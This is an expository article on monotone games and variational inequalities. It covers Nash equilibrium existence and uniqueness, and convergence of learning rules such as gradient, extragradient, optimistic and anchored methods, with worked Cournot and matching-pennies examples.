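# Monotone games and strongly convex payoff perturbations in learning Nash equilibria

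## Monotone games and variational inequalities

In a monotone game, the players' payoff gradients, taken together, satisfy an inequality much like the one that characterises concave functions. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. Computing one is hard in general, but in monotone games it reduces to solving a variational inequality, a well-understood mathematical problem. Monotone games include rock-paper-scissors, standard models of competing firms and some network problems.

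Monotonicity does not guarantee that players who adjust their strategies step by step will converge, because simple learning rules can circle an equilibrium forever. A common remedy is a payoff perturbation, which subtracts from each player's payoff a penalty on that player's own strategy. The penalty is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward at least as fast as some quadratic. It is zero at one strategy, called the anchor, and is multiplied by a number μ, the perturbation strength. The game with penalties has its own Nash equilibrium, the perturbed equilibrium, which usually lies a little way from the equilibrium of the original game.

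### Continuous games and the gradient map

In a continuous game, each of n players picks a strategy xᵢ from a set Xᵢ of vectors. Player i receives a payoff uᵢ(x), which depends on the whole strategy profile x = (x₁, …, xₙ). X is the set of all profiles, and x₋ᵢ denotes the strategies of everyone except player i. The standard theory assumes that each Xᵢ is compact (closed and bounded) and convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. It also assumes that each payoff is differentiable and concave in the player's own strategy, so when x₋ᵢ is fixed, the graph of uᵢ against xᵢ never rises above any of its tangents. Games that satisfy these assumptions are called concave games.

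A strategy can be, for example, a firm's output or a mixed strategy, which is a list of probabilities, one for each of a finite number of actions. With mixed strategies, a player's expected payoff is linear in the player's own probabilities, and Mertikopoulos and Zhou (2016) point out in *Learning in Games with Continuous Action Sets and Unknown Payoff Functions* that its gradient is the list of payoffs the individual actions would earn. Every finite game therefore becomes a concave game once the players may randomise.

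A profile x⋆ is a Nash equilibrium if

uᵢ(x⋆) ≥ uᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ⋆) for every player i and every xᵢ in Xᵢ.

The gradient map F collects the gradients of all the payoffs, each with respect to the player's own strategy and with the sign reversed:

F(x) = (−∇₁u₁(x), …, −∇ₙuₙ(x)).

Because of the minus sign, F points in the direction of decreasing payoffs, so a player improves by moving against it. The lecture notes *Foundations of Variational Inequalities* (Sakos, 2025) use the same sign. Much of the literature on learning, including Mertikopoulos and Zhou, uses the payoff gradients themselves, so every inequality there is reversed.

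Cournot competition, a nineteenth-century model of firms that choose how much to produce, gives a game small enough to solve by hand. Let two firms produce x and y units of the same good, each between 0 and 5, at a cost of 1 per unit. The market price is 10 − x − y. The first firm earns

u₁(x, y) = x(10 − x − y) − x = 9x − x² − xy,

and the second firm earns the same expression with x and y exchanged. Differentiating each payoff and reversing the sign gives

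F(x, y) = (2x + y − 9, x + 2y − 9).

Both components are zero only at (3, 3), where the price is 4 and each firm earns 9. Neither firm can earn more by changing only its own output, because a firm that produces x when the other produces 3 earns 6x − x², which peaks at x = 3.

### Equilibria as solutions of a variational inequality

Setting F to zero works in this market because the equilibrium lies in the interior of the strategy sets. Suppose instead that each firm could make at most 2 units. Both would then produce 2, and F(2, 2) = (−3, −3). Each firm would still gain from a larger output, which its capacity rules out. The variational inequality covers interior and boundary equilibria at once. It is the problem of finding a point x⋆ in X such that

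⟨F(x⋆), x − x⋆⟩ ≥ 0 for every x in X,

where the angle brackets denote the inner product, the sum of the products of matching components. Geometrically, no feasible move away from x⋆ makes an obtuse angle with F(x⋆). In the market with a capacity of 2, the left side is −3(x − 2) − 3(y − 2), which is never negative, since neither output can exceed 2. Guido Stampacchia gave the problem its name in the 1960s while working on partial differential equations. With a single player, it is the ordinary first-order condition for maximising a concave function over a convex set.

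In a concave game, the solutions of this inequality are exactly the Nash equilibria. Sakos credits the theorem to a 1974 paper by Alain Bensoussan and proves the two directions separately.

Suppose first that x⋆ is an equilibrium, and let xᵢ be any other strategy of player i. Because Xᵢ is convex, player i can move any fraction t of the way from xᵢ⋆ to xᵢ. Let g(t) be player i's payoff after that move, with the other players' strategies fixed. No such move increases the payoff at an equilibrium, so g(t) ≤ g(0) for every t between 0 and 1, and the slope of g at zero is at most zero. By the chain rule, this slope is ⟨∇ᵢuᵢ(x⋆), xᵢ − xᵢ⋆⟩. Reversing the sign and summing over all players gives the variational inequality.

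For the converse, suppose that x⋆ solves the variational inequality. Insert a profile x that differs from x⋆ only in player i's strategy. All other terms drop out, leaving ⟨∇ᵢuᵢ(x⋆), xᵢ − xᵢ⋆⟩ ≤ 0. A concave function lies below its tangents, and so

uᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ⋆) ≤ uᵢ(x⋆) + ⟨∇ᵢuᵢ(x⋆), xᵢ − xᵢ⋆⟩ ≤ uᵢ(x⋆).

Player i gains nothing by the change. The same holds for every player, so x⋆ is a Nash equilibrium.

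Without concavity, every Nash equilibrium still solves the variational inequality, but some solutions may not be equilibria. For example, if a single player has payoff x² on the interval from −1 to 1, the gradient vanishes at 0, so 0 solves the variational inequality even though it is the worst available choice. *Existence of Solutions for Non-monotone Variational Inequalities and Implications for Games* (2025) uses the term quasi-Nash equilibrium for points that satisfy only the first-order conditions.

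The step from equilibrium to variational inequality requires that the strategies available to each player not depend on what the others choose. If the players share a constraint, such as a common limit on pollution, only some of the Nash equilibria solve the variational inequality. *A distributed algorithm for average aggregative games with coupling constraints* (2017) calls the ones that do variational Nash equilibria.

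### Three degrees of monotonicity and Rosen's theorem

A concave game is monotone if

⟨F(x) − F(y), x − y⟩ ≥ 0 for all profiles x and y.

For a single player, the inequality is equivalent to concavity of the payoff, since it means that the marginal payoff never rises along any straight line. With several players, the inner product also contains cross effects, the influence of one player's strategy on another player's marginal payoff. These effects can be large as long as they do not outweigh the players' own diminishing returns. If x and y differ only in one player's strategy, the cross effects disappear and the inequality reduces to concavity in that strategy. Every monotone game is therefore concave, but many concave games, including coordination games, are not monotone.

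The game is strictly monotone if the inner product is positive whenever x and y differ. It is strongly monotone if some constant α > 0 satisfies

⟨F(x) − F(y), x − y⟩ ≥ α‖x − y‖² for all x and y,

where ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a vector. Strong monotonicity implies strict monotonicity, which implies monotonicity, and neither implication runs backwards. A single player with payoff −x⁴ on the interval from −1 to 1 has F(x) = 4x³. This map is strictly monotone, yet it is so flat near zero that no α works.

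The standard results on existence and uniqueness come from Rosen (1965), *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, which proved that every concave game has an equilibrium, even when one player's available strategies depend on the others' choices. Gérard Debreu had published an existence theorem for such games in 1952. The usual proof applies Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. Because the payoff is concave and the strategy set compact, a player's best replies to given opponents form a non-empty convex set. This set of best replies varies with the opponents' strategies in a suitably continuous way, so the theorem gives a strategy profile in which every player plays a best reply.

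Rosen's second result concerns uniqueness, under a condition that he called diagonal strict concavity. In terms of F, it holds if there are positive weights λ₁, …, λₙ such that

Σᵢ λᵢ⟨Fᵢ(x) − Fᵢ(y), xᵢ − yᵢ⟩ > 0 whenever x ≠ y.

If all the weights equal 1, this condition is strict monotonicity. Under the condition, a game with separate strategy sets has exactly one Nash equilibrium. To prove uniqueness when the weights equal 1, suppose x and y are both equilibria. The variational inequality gives ⟨F(x), y − x⟩ ≥ 0 at x and ⟨F(y), x − y⟩ ≥ 0 at y. Adding these yields ⟨F(x) − F(y), x − y⟩ ≤ 0, which contradicts strict monotonicity unless x = y. The same argument works for other weights because the variational inequality holds for each player separately, so each player's inequality can be multiplied by that player's weight before adding. Rosen also proved that a model in which the players' strategies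 change continuously over time converges to the unique equilibrium from any starting point.

Plain monotonicity does not give uniqueness. If every payoff is constant, then F is zero, the game is monotone, and every profile is an equilibrium. The set of equilibria does have a simple shape. If x⋆ is an equilibrium of a monotone game, then

⟨F(x), x − x⋆⟩ ≥ ⟨F(x⋆), x − x⋆⟩ ≥ 0 for every x in X.

This is the Minty form of the variational inequality, which evaluates F at the arbitrary point x instead of at the solution x⋆. If F is continuous, the converse also holds, so the solutions of the Minty form are exactly the equilibria. Each fixed x gives a linear condition on x⋆, so the set of equilibria is the intersection of X with a family of half-spaces, which is convex and compact (Duvocelle, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2018, *Learning in Time-Varying Games*). For learning, the Minty form means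 that the direction −F(x) never points away from an equilibrium.

| Property of the game | Condition for x ≠ y | Equilibria on compact convex strategy sets |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone | ⟨F(x) − F(y), x − y⟩ ≥ 0 | At least one; the set is convex and compact |
| Strictly monotone | ⟨F(x) − F(y), x − y⟩ > 0 | Exactly one |
| Strongly monotone | ⟨F(x) − F(y), x − y⟩ ≥ α‖x − y‖² | Exactly one |
| Diagonally strictly concave | Σᵢ λᵢ⟨Fᵢ(x) − Fᵢ(y), xᵢ − yᵢ⟩ > 0 | Exactly one |

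Strict monotonicity does not guarantee a solution when the strategy set is unbounded. For example, a single player who may choose any real number x and receives payoff −eˣ has a strictly monotone F but no best choice, since a smaller x always gives a higher payoff. Strong monotonicity guarantees exactly one solution on any closed convex set, bounded or not, and *A variational inequality framework for network games* (2017) relies on it for that reason.

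Papers define "monotone" differently. Mertikopoulos and Zhou use it for games that meet the strict inequality. Bravo, Leslie and Mertikopoulos (2018) do the same in *Bandit Learning in Concave N-Person Games*, but also allow Rosen's weights. Theorems about "monotone games" in either paper therefore do not cover matching pennies or rock-paper-scissors.

### Testing for monotonicity

Suppose F is differentiable, and let J(x) be its Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives. The game is monotone if and only if the symmetric part of J(x), the average of J(x) and its transpose, has no negative eigenvalue at any profile x. It is strongly monotone with constant α if and only if all of these eigenvalues are at least α. If the strategy sets have lower dimension than the space containing them, as sets of probabilities do, the eigenvalue conditions apply only to the symmetric part restricted to directions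 in which players can move.

In the Cournot market the Jacobian is the same at every profile, with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). It is symmetric, and its eigenvalues are 1 and 3. The game is therefore strongly monotone with α = 1. Direct calculation confirms it. For two profiles that differ by a in the first firm's output and b in the second's, the inner product is

2a² + 2ab + 2b² = a² + b² + (a + b)²,

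which is never less than a² + b². The eigenvalue 3 belongs to changes in which both firms expand together, and the eigenvalue 1 to changes in which one firm expands as much as the other contracts. For n firms in a market where each extra unit lowers the price by b, the eigenvalues become b and (n + 1)b, according to Mertikopoulos and Zhou.

The same authors point out that monotonicity can fail if the firms' outputs affect the price unequally. Let the price be 10 − b₁x − b₂y. The Jacobian then has rows (2b₁, b₂) and (b₁, 2b₂), and its symmetric part has a negative eigenvalue when one slope is more than about 13.9 times the other. With Rosen's weights λ₁ = b₁ and λ₂ = b₂, the weighted matrix has rows (2b₁², b₁b₂) and (b₁b₂, 2b₂²), which is positive definite for all positive slopes. The equilibrium is therefore unique in every such market, even where F is not monotone. Multiplying each firm's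 payoff by its own slope also makes the game monotone without changing any firm's best choice, so monotonicity in the narrow sense depends partly on the units in which each payoff is measured.

One calculation is enough to check monotonicity in these examples because their payoffs are quadratic, but in general the test has to hold at infinitely many profiles. In *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies*, Leon, Sakos and colleagues (2025) proved that deciding whether a game with polynomial payoffs is monotone is NP-hard once some payoff has degree three or more in the player's own strategy, so no efficient general method exists unless P = NP. They also constructed a sequence of sufficient tests, each stronger than the one before. Each test checks whether a certain polynomial can be written as a sum of squares, which would prove that it is never negative.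 Every test runs in polynomial time, but later tests take more computation. Almost every monotone polynomial game passes some test in the sequence. In practice, most authors avoid the problem by working with families of games whose monotonicity follows from their structure.

### Matching pennies and other members of the class

In matching pennies two players each show one side of a coin. The first wins 1 from the second if the sides match and loses 1 if they differ. Let x and y be the probabilities with which the two players show heads. The first player's expected payoff is (2x − 1)(2y − 1), the second player's is the negative of that, and

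F(x, y) = (2 − 4y, 4x − 2).

If two profiles differ by a in the first probability and b in the second, F differs by (−4b, 4a), and the inner product of these differences is −4ab + 4ab = 0. This holds for every pair of profiles, so the game is monotone but not strictly monotone. Rosen's uniqueness condition also fails, because unequal weights leave a nonzero multiple of ab, which is negative for some a and b. The game still has only one equilibrium, in which both players show heads half the time, so strict monotonicity is not necessary for uniqueness, though it is sufficient.

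Because ⟨F(x), x − x⋆⟩ is zero here, F(x) is perpendicular to the line from x to the equilibrium x⋆ at every profile x. Players who follow their payoff gradients therefore move neither towards the equilibrium nor away from it to first order, which is why learning rules can end up circling it. In the Cournot market, ⟨F(x), x − x⋆⟩ is instead at least the squared distance to the equilibrium, so the gradients always pull the players towards it.

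Matching pennies belongs to two larger families that *Adaptively Perturbed Mirror Descent for Learning in Games* (Abe, Ariu and colleagues, 2024) lists among the monotone games. One is the zero-sum polymatrix game, in which each player plays a separate two-player zero-sum game against every other player, uses the same mixed strategy in all of them, and receives the sum of the payoffs. The inner product then has one pair of terms for each pair of players. Since one player's gain is the other's loss, the two terms in each pair cancel, and the total is always zero, as in matching pennies.

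In a concave-convex game, one player maximizes a function f(x, y) over x and the other minimizes it over y, where f is concave in x and convex in y. Here F = (−∇ₓf, ∇ᵧf). The game is monotone because, for any two profiles (x, y) and (x′, y′), concavity gives a tangent inequality in x at each profile and convexity gives one in y at each profile. Adding these four inequalities cancels the values of f and leaves ⟨F(x, y) − F(x′, y′), (x − x′, y − y′)⟩ ≥ 0. Two-player zero-sum games in mixed strategies are the special case in which f is linear in each argument. If f is strongly concave in x and strongly convex in y, the game is strongly monotone.

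Games with a concave potential form another family. A potential is a single function whose change equals the change in a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes strategy. F is then the negative gradient of the potential, so F is monotone exactly when the potential is concave, and the equilibria are the maximisers of the potential. Bravo and colleagues add several applied models that meet Rosen's strict condition, including a class of traffic games on parallel links, where each player splits a load over several routes. Their resource auction, which divides a resource among bidders in proportion to their bids, needs unequal weights, with each bidder's weight equal to one divided by that bidder's marginal gain from the resource.

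### Measuring distance from equilibrium

An algorithm seldom reaches an equilibrium exactly, so results need a measure of how far a profile is from one. Exploitability is how much the players could gain by best responding to the current strategies. Summed over players, it is

Expl(x) = Σᵢ [max uᵢ(x′ᵢ, x₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(x)],

where each maximum runs over all strategies x′ᵢ in Xᵢ. Some papers divide the sum by the number of players, which halves the figure in a two-player game. Exploitability is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium and has the same unit as the payoffs.

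The gap function replaces the payoffs with their gradients:

Gap(x) = max ⟨F(x), x − y⟩, with the maximum over all profiles y in X.

The gap function cannot be negative, since y = x is allowed, and it is zero exactly when x solves the variational inequality. Because concave payoffs lie below their tangents, the gap function is at least the summed exploitability. The two are equal for mixed strategies in a finite game, where each payoff is linear in the player's own strategy, but they can differ greatly elsewhere. Suppose that both Cournot firms produce 4 units. Each earns 4 and could earn 6.25 by cutting its own output to 2.5, so the summed exploitability is 4.5. With outputs between 0 and 5, the gap function is 24. If each firm had to make at least 2 units, the gap would drop to 12 while the exploitability stayed at 4.5. A gap value is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the size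 of the strategy sets.

A learning rule produces a sequence of profiles x¹, x², …, xᵀ over T steps. The last iterate is xᵀ, and the average iterate is (x¹ + … + xᵀ)/T, though some papers weight the average by step size. The average can be an equilibrium even when the last iterate is far from one. If players in matching pennies run through the four combinations of heads and tails once each, the average is the equilibrium, with exploitability zero, but in every round the loser could have gained 2 by showing the other side. Mertikopoulos and Zhou argue that the sequence of actual play is what matters in a game, since it determines the payoffs the players receive.

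Results also depend on what the players observe after each step. With exact feedback, player i sees the true gradient, −Fᵢ(xᵗ). With noisy feedback, the player sees −Fᵢ(xᵗ) + ξᵢᵗ, where ξᵢᵗ is a random error, usually with mean zero and bounded variance. With payoff-only feedback, also called bandit feedback, the player sees only the payoff uᵢ(xᵗ) and must estimate the gradient from it. Bravo and colleagues explain why this is harder in a game than when optimising alone. A lone optimiser can evaluate the same function at two nearby points and compare the results, but in a game the other players may change their actions between the two evaluations, which changes the function.

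### Entropy and divergences

Penalties on strategies, and limits on how far a strategy may move in one step, both need a measure of spread or distance. For a mixed strategy p, the entropy

H(p) = −Σₐ p(a) ln p(a)

is the usual measure of randomness, with the sum running over the actions a. It is 0 for a strategy that always plays the same action, and it reaches its maximum, ln d, when all d actions are equally likely. The negative of the entropy is strongly convex, so adding a multiple of H(p) to a player's payoff is a payoff perturbation. Up to a constant, its anchor is the uniform strategy.

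The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares a mixed strategy p with another one, q:

KL(p, q) = Σₐ p(a) ln(p(a)/q(a)).

KL(p, q) is zero if p = q and positive otherwise. If q is uniform, it equals ln d − H(p). The order of the arguments matters, so KL is not a distance in the ordinary sense. For p = (0.9, 0.1) and q = (0.5, 0.5), KL(p, q) is about 0.37 and KL(q, p) is about 0.51.

A Bregman divergence generalises this construction to any differentiable, strictly convex function h:

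D(p, q) = h(p) − h(q) − ⟨∇h(q), p − q⟩.

D(p, q) is the height of h at p above the tangent to h at q. The two standard choices of h are half the squared length of a vector, for which D is half the squared distance between p and q, and the negative entropy, for which D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If h is strongly convex with constant K, then D(p, q) is at least (K/2)‖p − q‖², so a sequence whose divergence from a point tends to zero also converges to that point in norm. At the boundary of the strategy set, half the squared distance stays finite, but KL(p, q) is infinite if q gives probability zero to an action that p uses.

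## Proofs about learning with unaltered payoffs

A monotone game on compact strategy sets always has an equilibrium, and the payoff gradients never point away from it, but players who follow those gradients may still not converge to it. Convergence depends on the step size, the learning rule, and whether one looks at the last iterate or the average.

### How a gradient step changes the distance to equilibrium

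Write z for a strategy profile and Π for the map that takes any point to the nearest profile in X. In a simultaneous gradient step of size h, all players move at once along their own payoff gradients, and z becomes Π(z − hF(z)). Most results assume that F is Lipschitz, which means that some constant L satisfies ‖F(z) − F(z′)‖ ≤ L‖z − z′‖ for all profiles. For any equilibrium z⋆,

‖z − z⋆ − h(F(z) − F(z⋆))‖² = ‖z − z⋆‖² − 2h⟨F(z) − F(z⋆), z − z⋆⟩ + h²‖F(z) − F(z⋆)‖².

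Projection never increases the distance between two points, and a step from z⋆ leads back to z⋆, so the left side is an upper bound on the new squared distance. In a strongly monotone game, the left side is at most 1 − 2hα + h²L² times the old squared distance, so the step is a contraction whenever h is below 2α/L². In the Cournot market, where α = 1 and L = 3, a step of size 1/9 brings the firms at least 5.7 percent closer to equilibrium. Monotonicity alone ensures only that the middle term does not add to the distance. The factor in the bound is then 1 + h²L², which allows the distance to grow.

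A very small game attains that bound exactly. One player chooses x between −1 and 1 and pays a cost of xy, while the other chooses y in the same range and pays −xy. This is matching pennies in other coordinates, with x and y standing for each player's probability of heads minus the probability of tails. The only equilibrium is (0, 0), the gradient map is F(x, y) = (y, −x), and a gradient step takes (x, y) to (x − hy, y + hx). Since

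(x − hy)² + (y + hx)² = (1 + h²)(x² + y²),

every step multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by √(1 + h²). With h = 0.1, players who start at distance 0.1 pass distance 1 on step 463. Eventually a player runs into the limit at 1 or −1. From then on the distance never falls below 1, because a projected step leaves at least one coordinate at its limit and any other step increases the distance. The summed exploitability in this game is |x| + |y|, so it too stays at 1 or more, out of a possible 2.

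Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't reverse it. In continuous time, the players follow dx/dt = −y and dy/dt = x, so they circle (0, 0). Shrinking the steps over time doesn't make them converge either. With step sizes 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, players who start close enough to (0, 0) to avoid the boundary keep circling it forever, and their distance from it grows by a total factor of about 1.92.

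### Poincaré recurrence

Circling is normal in finite games with mixed strategies. A player's expected payoff is linear in that player's own probabilities, so the player's own block of the Jacobian of F is zero. The eigenvalues of the Jacobian's symmetric part, restricted to feasible directions, therefore sum to zero. In a monotone game none of them is negative, so all of them are zero, and ⟨F(z) − F(z′), z − z′⟩ = 0 for all pairs of profiles. The strict inequality behind Rosen's convergence theorem therefore never holds in a finite game where at least one player has more than one action.

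*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves its results for a large family of learning rules called follow-the-regularised-leader. Player i keeps a vector of scores sᵢ, the total payoff that each action would have earned so far, and plays the mixed strategy that maximises ⟨sᵢ, xᵢ⟩ − ψᵢ(xᵢ), where the regulariser ψᵢ is a strictly convex function. If ψᵢ is the negative entropy, the rule is multiplicative weights, which in continuous time is the replicator dynamics of evolutionary biology. The regulariser differs from a payoff perturbation because it is subtracted only once, from a total that can keep growing, and leaves the payoffs that make up the scores unchanged.

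Their theorem concerns two-player zero-sum games that have an interior equilibrium, one in which both players use every action with positive probability. In continuous time, almost every path of play returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. This property, called Poincaré recurrence, rules out convergence. The proof uses a quantity and a volume that both stay constant.

The constant quantity is

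G = Σᵢ [ψᵢ*(sᵢ) − ⟨sᵢ, xᵢ⋆⟩], where ψᵢ*(sᵢ) is the maximum of ⟨sᵢ, xᵢ⟩ − ψᵢ(xᵢ) over player i's strategies.

When both regularisers are negative entropies, G equals the sum of the divergences KL(xᵢ⋆, xᵢ) up to a constant. In matching pennies this means that p(1 − p)q(1 − q) never changes, where p and q are the two probabilities of heads. To see why G is constant in general, note that the gradient of ψᵢ* at sᵢ is the strategy xᵢ itself, and that the scores grow at the rate of the current payoffs. In a two-player game the rate of change of G is therefore

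u₁(x₁, x₂) − u₁(x₁⋆, x₂) + u₂(x₁, x₂) − u₂(x₁, x₂⋆).

The first and third terms cancel because the game is zero-sum. At an interior equilibrium each player is indifferent between all actions, so x₁⋆ earns the value of the game against every x₂, and x₂⋆ earns minus that value against every x₁. The remaining terms therefore cancel too.

To show that the flow preserves volume, Mertikopoulos and colleagues track the differences between the scores of each player's actions, which determine the strategies. The rate at which player i's score differences change depends on the opponent's strategy, not on player i's own. The flow of score differences therefore has zero divergence, so by Liouville's formula a set of starting points keeps its volume as it moves and cannot shrink to a point. The score differences also stay bounded because G is constant. Poincaré proved in 1890 that a volume-preserving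 flow with bounded paths is recurrent, so this flow is too.

Without an interior equilibrium, the cancellation in the argument fails, since an action that no equilibrium uses can earn strictly less than the value. G then decreases while players still use such actions. Play approaches the set of strategies that use only actions played in some equilibrium, and cycles within that set. If rock-paper-scissors had a fourth move that lost to everything, the probability of playing it would fall to zero and the cycle among the other three would continue. Play converges to a single point only if the game has a unique equilibrium and that equilibrium is pure. Recurrence also holds for zero-sum polymatrix games with an interior equilibrium, and the players may use different regularisers.

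Many games, such as poker, have several moves and hidden information. *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (Perolat, Munos and colleagues, 2020) extends the theorem to monotone games of this kind. Each player keeps separate scores for each situation they can recognise, weighted by the probability that the other players' choices lead there. G is given matching weights, and the same two steps show that learning cycles whenever the equilibrium is interior.

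### Why averages converge anyway

A player's regret after T rounds is the payoff of the best fixed strategy in hindsight minus the payoff the player received. A rule is no-regret if its regret grows more slowly than T whatever the opponents do. In continuous time, total regret under follow-the-regularised-leader never exceeds a constant, the difference between the largest and smallest values of the regulariser. The rule therefore meets a strong standard of individual performance even when play cycles for ever.

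In a two-player zero-sum game, low regret is enough for the players' average strategies to converge to equilibrium. The payoffs received sum to zero in every round, so adding the players' regrets and dividing by T gives the best payoff player 1 could get against player 2's average strategy plus the best payoff player 2 could get against player 1's. This is the summed exploitability of the average iterate, since the payoffs at the pair of averages also sum to zero. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) proves the same identity for zero-sum polymatrix games. In concave-convex games, the summed regret divided by T is an upper bound on the exploitability. Standard learning rules have regret of order √T against any opponent, so the exploitability of the average falls at least as fast as 1/√T.

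The average is hard to use when a neural network represents the strategy, because the network's output is a nonlinear function of its weights, so averaging the weights of successive networks does not average their strategies. Perolat and colleagues give this as their reason for wanting the last iterate to converge. They cite neural fictitious self-play, which learns an average strategy from stored examples and used two data stores that were 600 and 2,000 times the size of the game. Even when the strategy is an explicit table of probabilities, the program must store a second table for the average and update it throughout. If the payoffs are not concave-convex, as in the training of most neural networks, the identity above fails and the average has no guarantee.

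### Looking ahead before stepping

The circling can be removed without averaging or changing the payoffs. Perturbing the payoffs also removes it, but moves the equilibrium. In the xy game, the pair (x, y) can be treated as the complex number z = x + iy. The change −hF(z) is then ihz, so a simultaneous gradient step multiplies z by 1 + ih, whose absolute value is √(1 + h²).

The distance to the equilibrium grows because the players use the gradient at the point they are leaving. If they could use the gradient at the point they are about to reach, the new point would satisfy z′ = z + ihz′, so z′ = z/(1 − ih), and the distance would be multiplied by 1/√(1 + h²), which is less than 1. This implicit rule is the proximal point method. Players normally cannot carry it out, because they would need the gradient at z′ to compute z′.

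The extragradient method, which Galina Korpelevich published in 1976, approximates it with a trial step:

wₖ = Π(zₖ − hF(zₖ)), then zₖ₊₁ = Π(zₖ − hF(wₖ)).

In the xy game, away from the boundary, the trial point is (1 + ih)z and the new point is z + ih(1 + ih)z = (1 − h² + ih)z. Each step therefore multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by (1 − h²)² + h² = 1 − h² + h⁴. This factor is below 1 for every h between 0 and 1, and smallest at h = 1/√2, where about 16 steps reduce the distance tenfold. Golowich, Pattathil and colleagues (*Last Iterate is Slower than Averaged Iterate*, 2020) write the same update in matrix form for all games with a linear F.

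Optimistic gradient steps, due to Leonid Popov in 1980, save the second gradient evaluation by reusing the one from the previous round:

wₖ₊₁ = Π(zₖ − hF(wₖ)), then zₖ₊₁ = Π(zₖ − hF(wₖ₊₁)).

The players play the points wₖ. Without projections, eliminating zₖ gives wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − 2hF(wₖ) + hF(wₖ₋₁), a step that uses twice the newest gradient minus the previous one. In the xy game this becomes wₖ₊₁ = (1 + 2ih)wₖ − ihwₖ₋₁. Its solutions combine powers of the two roots of λ² − (1 + 2ih)λ + ih = 0, which are (1 + 2ih ± √(1 − 4h²))/2. If h is below 1/2, the larger root has squared absolute value (1 + √(1 − 4h²))/2, which is less than 1.

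| Rule in the xy game | Long-run factor on the distance per step | h = 0.1 | h = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous gradient | √(1 + h²) | 1.005 | 1.077 |
| Proximal point | 1/√(1 + h²) | 0.995 | 0.928 |
| Extragradient | √(1 − h² + h⁴) | 0.995 | 0.930 |
| Optimistic gradient | √((1 + √(1 − 4h²))/2) | 0.995 | 0.894 |

Extragradient, unlike the optimistic method, needs two gradients per step, so in a repeated game the players must play the trial point to learn its gradient. It also lacks the optimistic method's no-regret guarantee. For these reasons, Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng (2022), in *Tight Last-Iterate Convergence of the Extragradient and the Optimistic Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm*, regard the optimistic method as the more natural model of independent learners.

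### Rates that hold for every monotone game

Convergence is faster in the xy game than it is in general. If the players' costs are νxy and −νxy with a small coupling ν, each extragradient step multiplies the distance to equilibrium by √(1 − h²ν² + h⁴ν⁴), which is close to 1. With ν = 1/(h√T), the players cover only about 39 percent of the distance in T steps. The length of F is then ν times the remaining distance, or about 0.61/(h√T) times the initial distance. The players cannot raise h to match the weak coupling if the same game also contains a strong one, because h has to stay below 1/L. Therefore no rate better than 1/√T can hold for all these games.

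Golowich and colleagues turned this idea into a general lower bound for the last iterate of methods that repeat one fixed update using only the latest profile, including extragradient. They showed that the bound still holds when the step size decreases. The averages of extragradient converge at a rate of 1/T, which is the best any gradient-based method can do in the worst case. For the last iterate, they proved a matching upper bound, showing that the length of F after T steps is at most 2D/(h√T), where D is the initial distance to an equilibrium. Their proof assumed that the strategy sets are unbounded and that both F and its derivatives are Lipschitz.

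The first condition excludes games with mixed strategies, whose strategy sets are bounded. Cai and colleagues removed both conditions in 2022. For any monotone Lipschitz F and any closed convex strategy set on which an equilibrium exists, the last iterates of both methods converge at the rate 1/√T, measured by the gap function. For extragradient the argument has two parts. Each step satisfies

‖zₖ₊₁ − z⋆‖² ≤ ‖zₖ − z⋆‖² − (1 − h²L²)‖zₖ − wₖ‖²,

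so over T steps the squared trial moves ‖zₖ − wₖ‖² can add up to no more than D²/(1 − h²L²), and at least one of them must be of order 1/T. This shows that some iterate is good, but not that the last one is. To carry the bound to the end, they needed a measure of error that never increases. The gap function does not qualify, since it can rise from one step to the next even in simple games. They used the tangent residual, the length of −F(z) after removing the part that pushes against the boundary. They found the proof that it never increases by computer, with the sum-of-squares technique that also serves to certify monotonicity. The original certificate was an identity between polynomials of degree eight in 27 variables, which they later simplified.

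Both methods keep their 1/√T rate under some drift in the payoffs. Chen and Yu (2025), in *Classic but Everlasting*, study gradients that differ from those of a fixed monotone game by an error that shrinks to zero over the rounds. They prove the rate on bounded sets if the largest error in each round, summed over all rounds, is finite and the tail of that sum shrinks at least as fast as 1/T. With persistent random noise in the gradients, neither method converges with a constant step size.

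### Pulling back to the starting point

The lower bound of Golowich and colleagues leaves room for methods that remember more than the latest profile. One idea, from a 1967 paper by Benjamin Halpern on fixed points, is to mix into every step a little of the starting point z₀, with a weight that shrinks over time. Yoon and Ryu (2021), in *Accelerated Algorithms for Smooth Convex-Concave Minimax Problems*, combined this with extragradient on unbounded sets:

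wₖ = zₖ + (z₀ − zₖ)/(k + 2) − hF(zₖ), then zₖ₊₁ = zₖ + (z₀ − zₖ)/(k + 2) − hF(wₖ).

The length of F falls as 1/k, compared with 1/√k for extragradient. They proved a lower bound of the same order, so the method is optimal up to a constant. They attribute the faster rate to the pull towards z₀, which dampens the oscillations. *Fast Extra Gradient Methods for Smooth Structured Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems* (Lee and Kim, 2021) lists several other methods built on Halpern's idea that reach the same rate. Later versions also achieve a 1/T rate on bounded strategy sets, and one of them, based on optimistic steps, is a no-regret rule.

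The pull has the same form as the gradient of a quadratic penalty centred on z₀, and its strength shrinks as 1/k. Anchored methods are therefore the most similar to payoff perturbation of the rules in this section, but they leave the players' payoffs unaltered and converge to an equilibrium of the original game.

### Turning average iterates into last iterates

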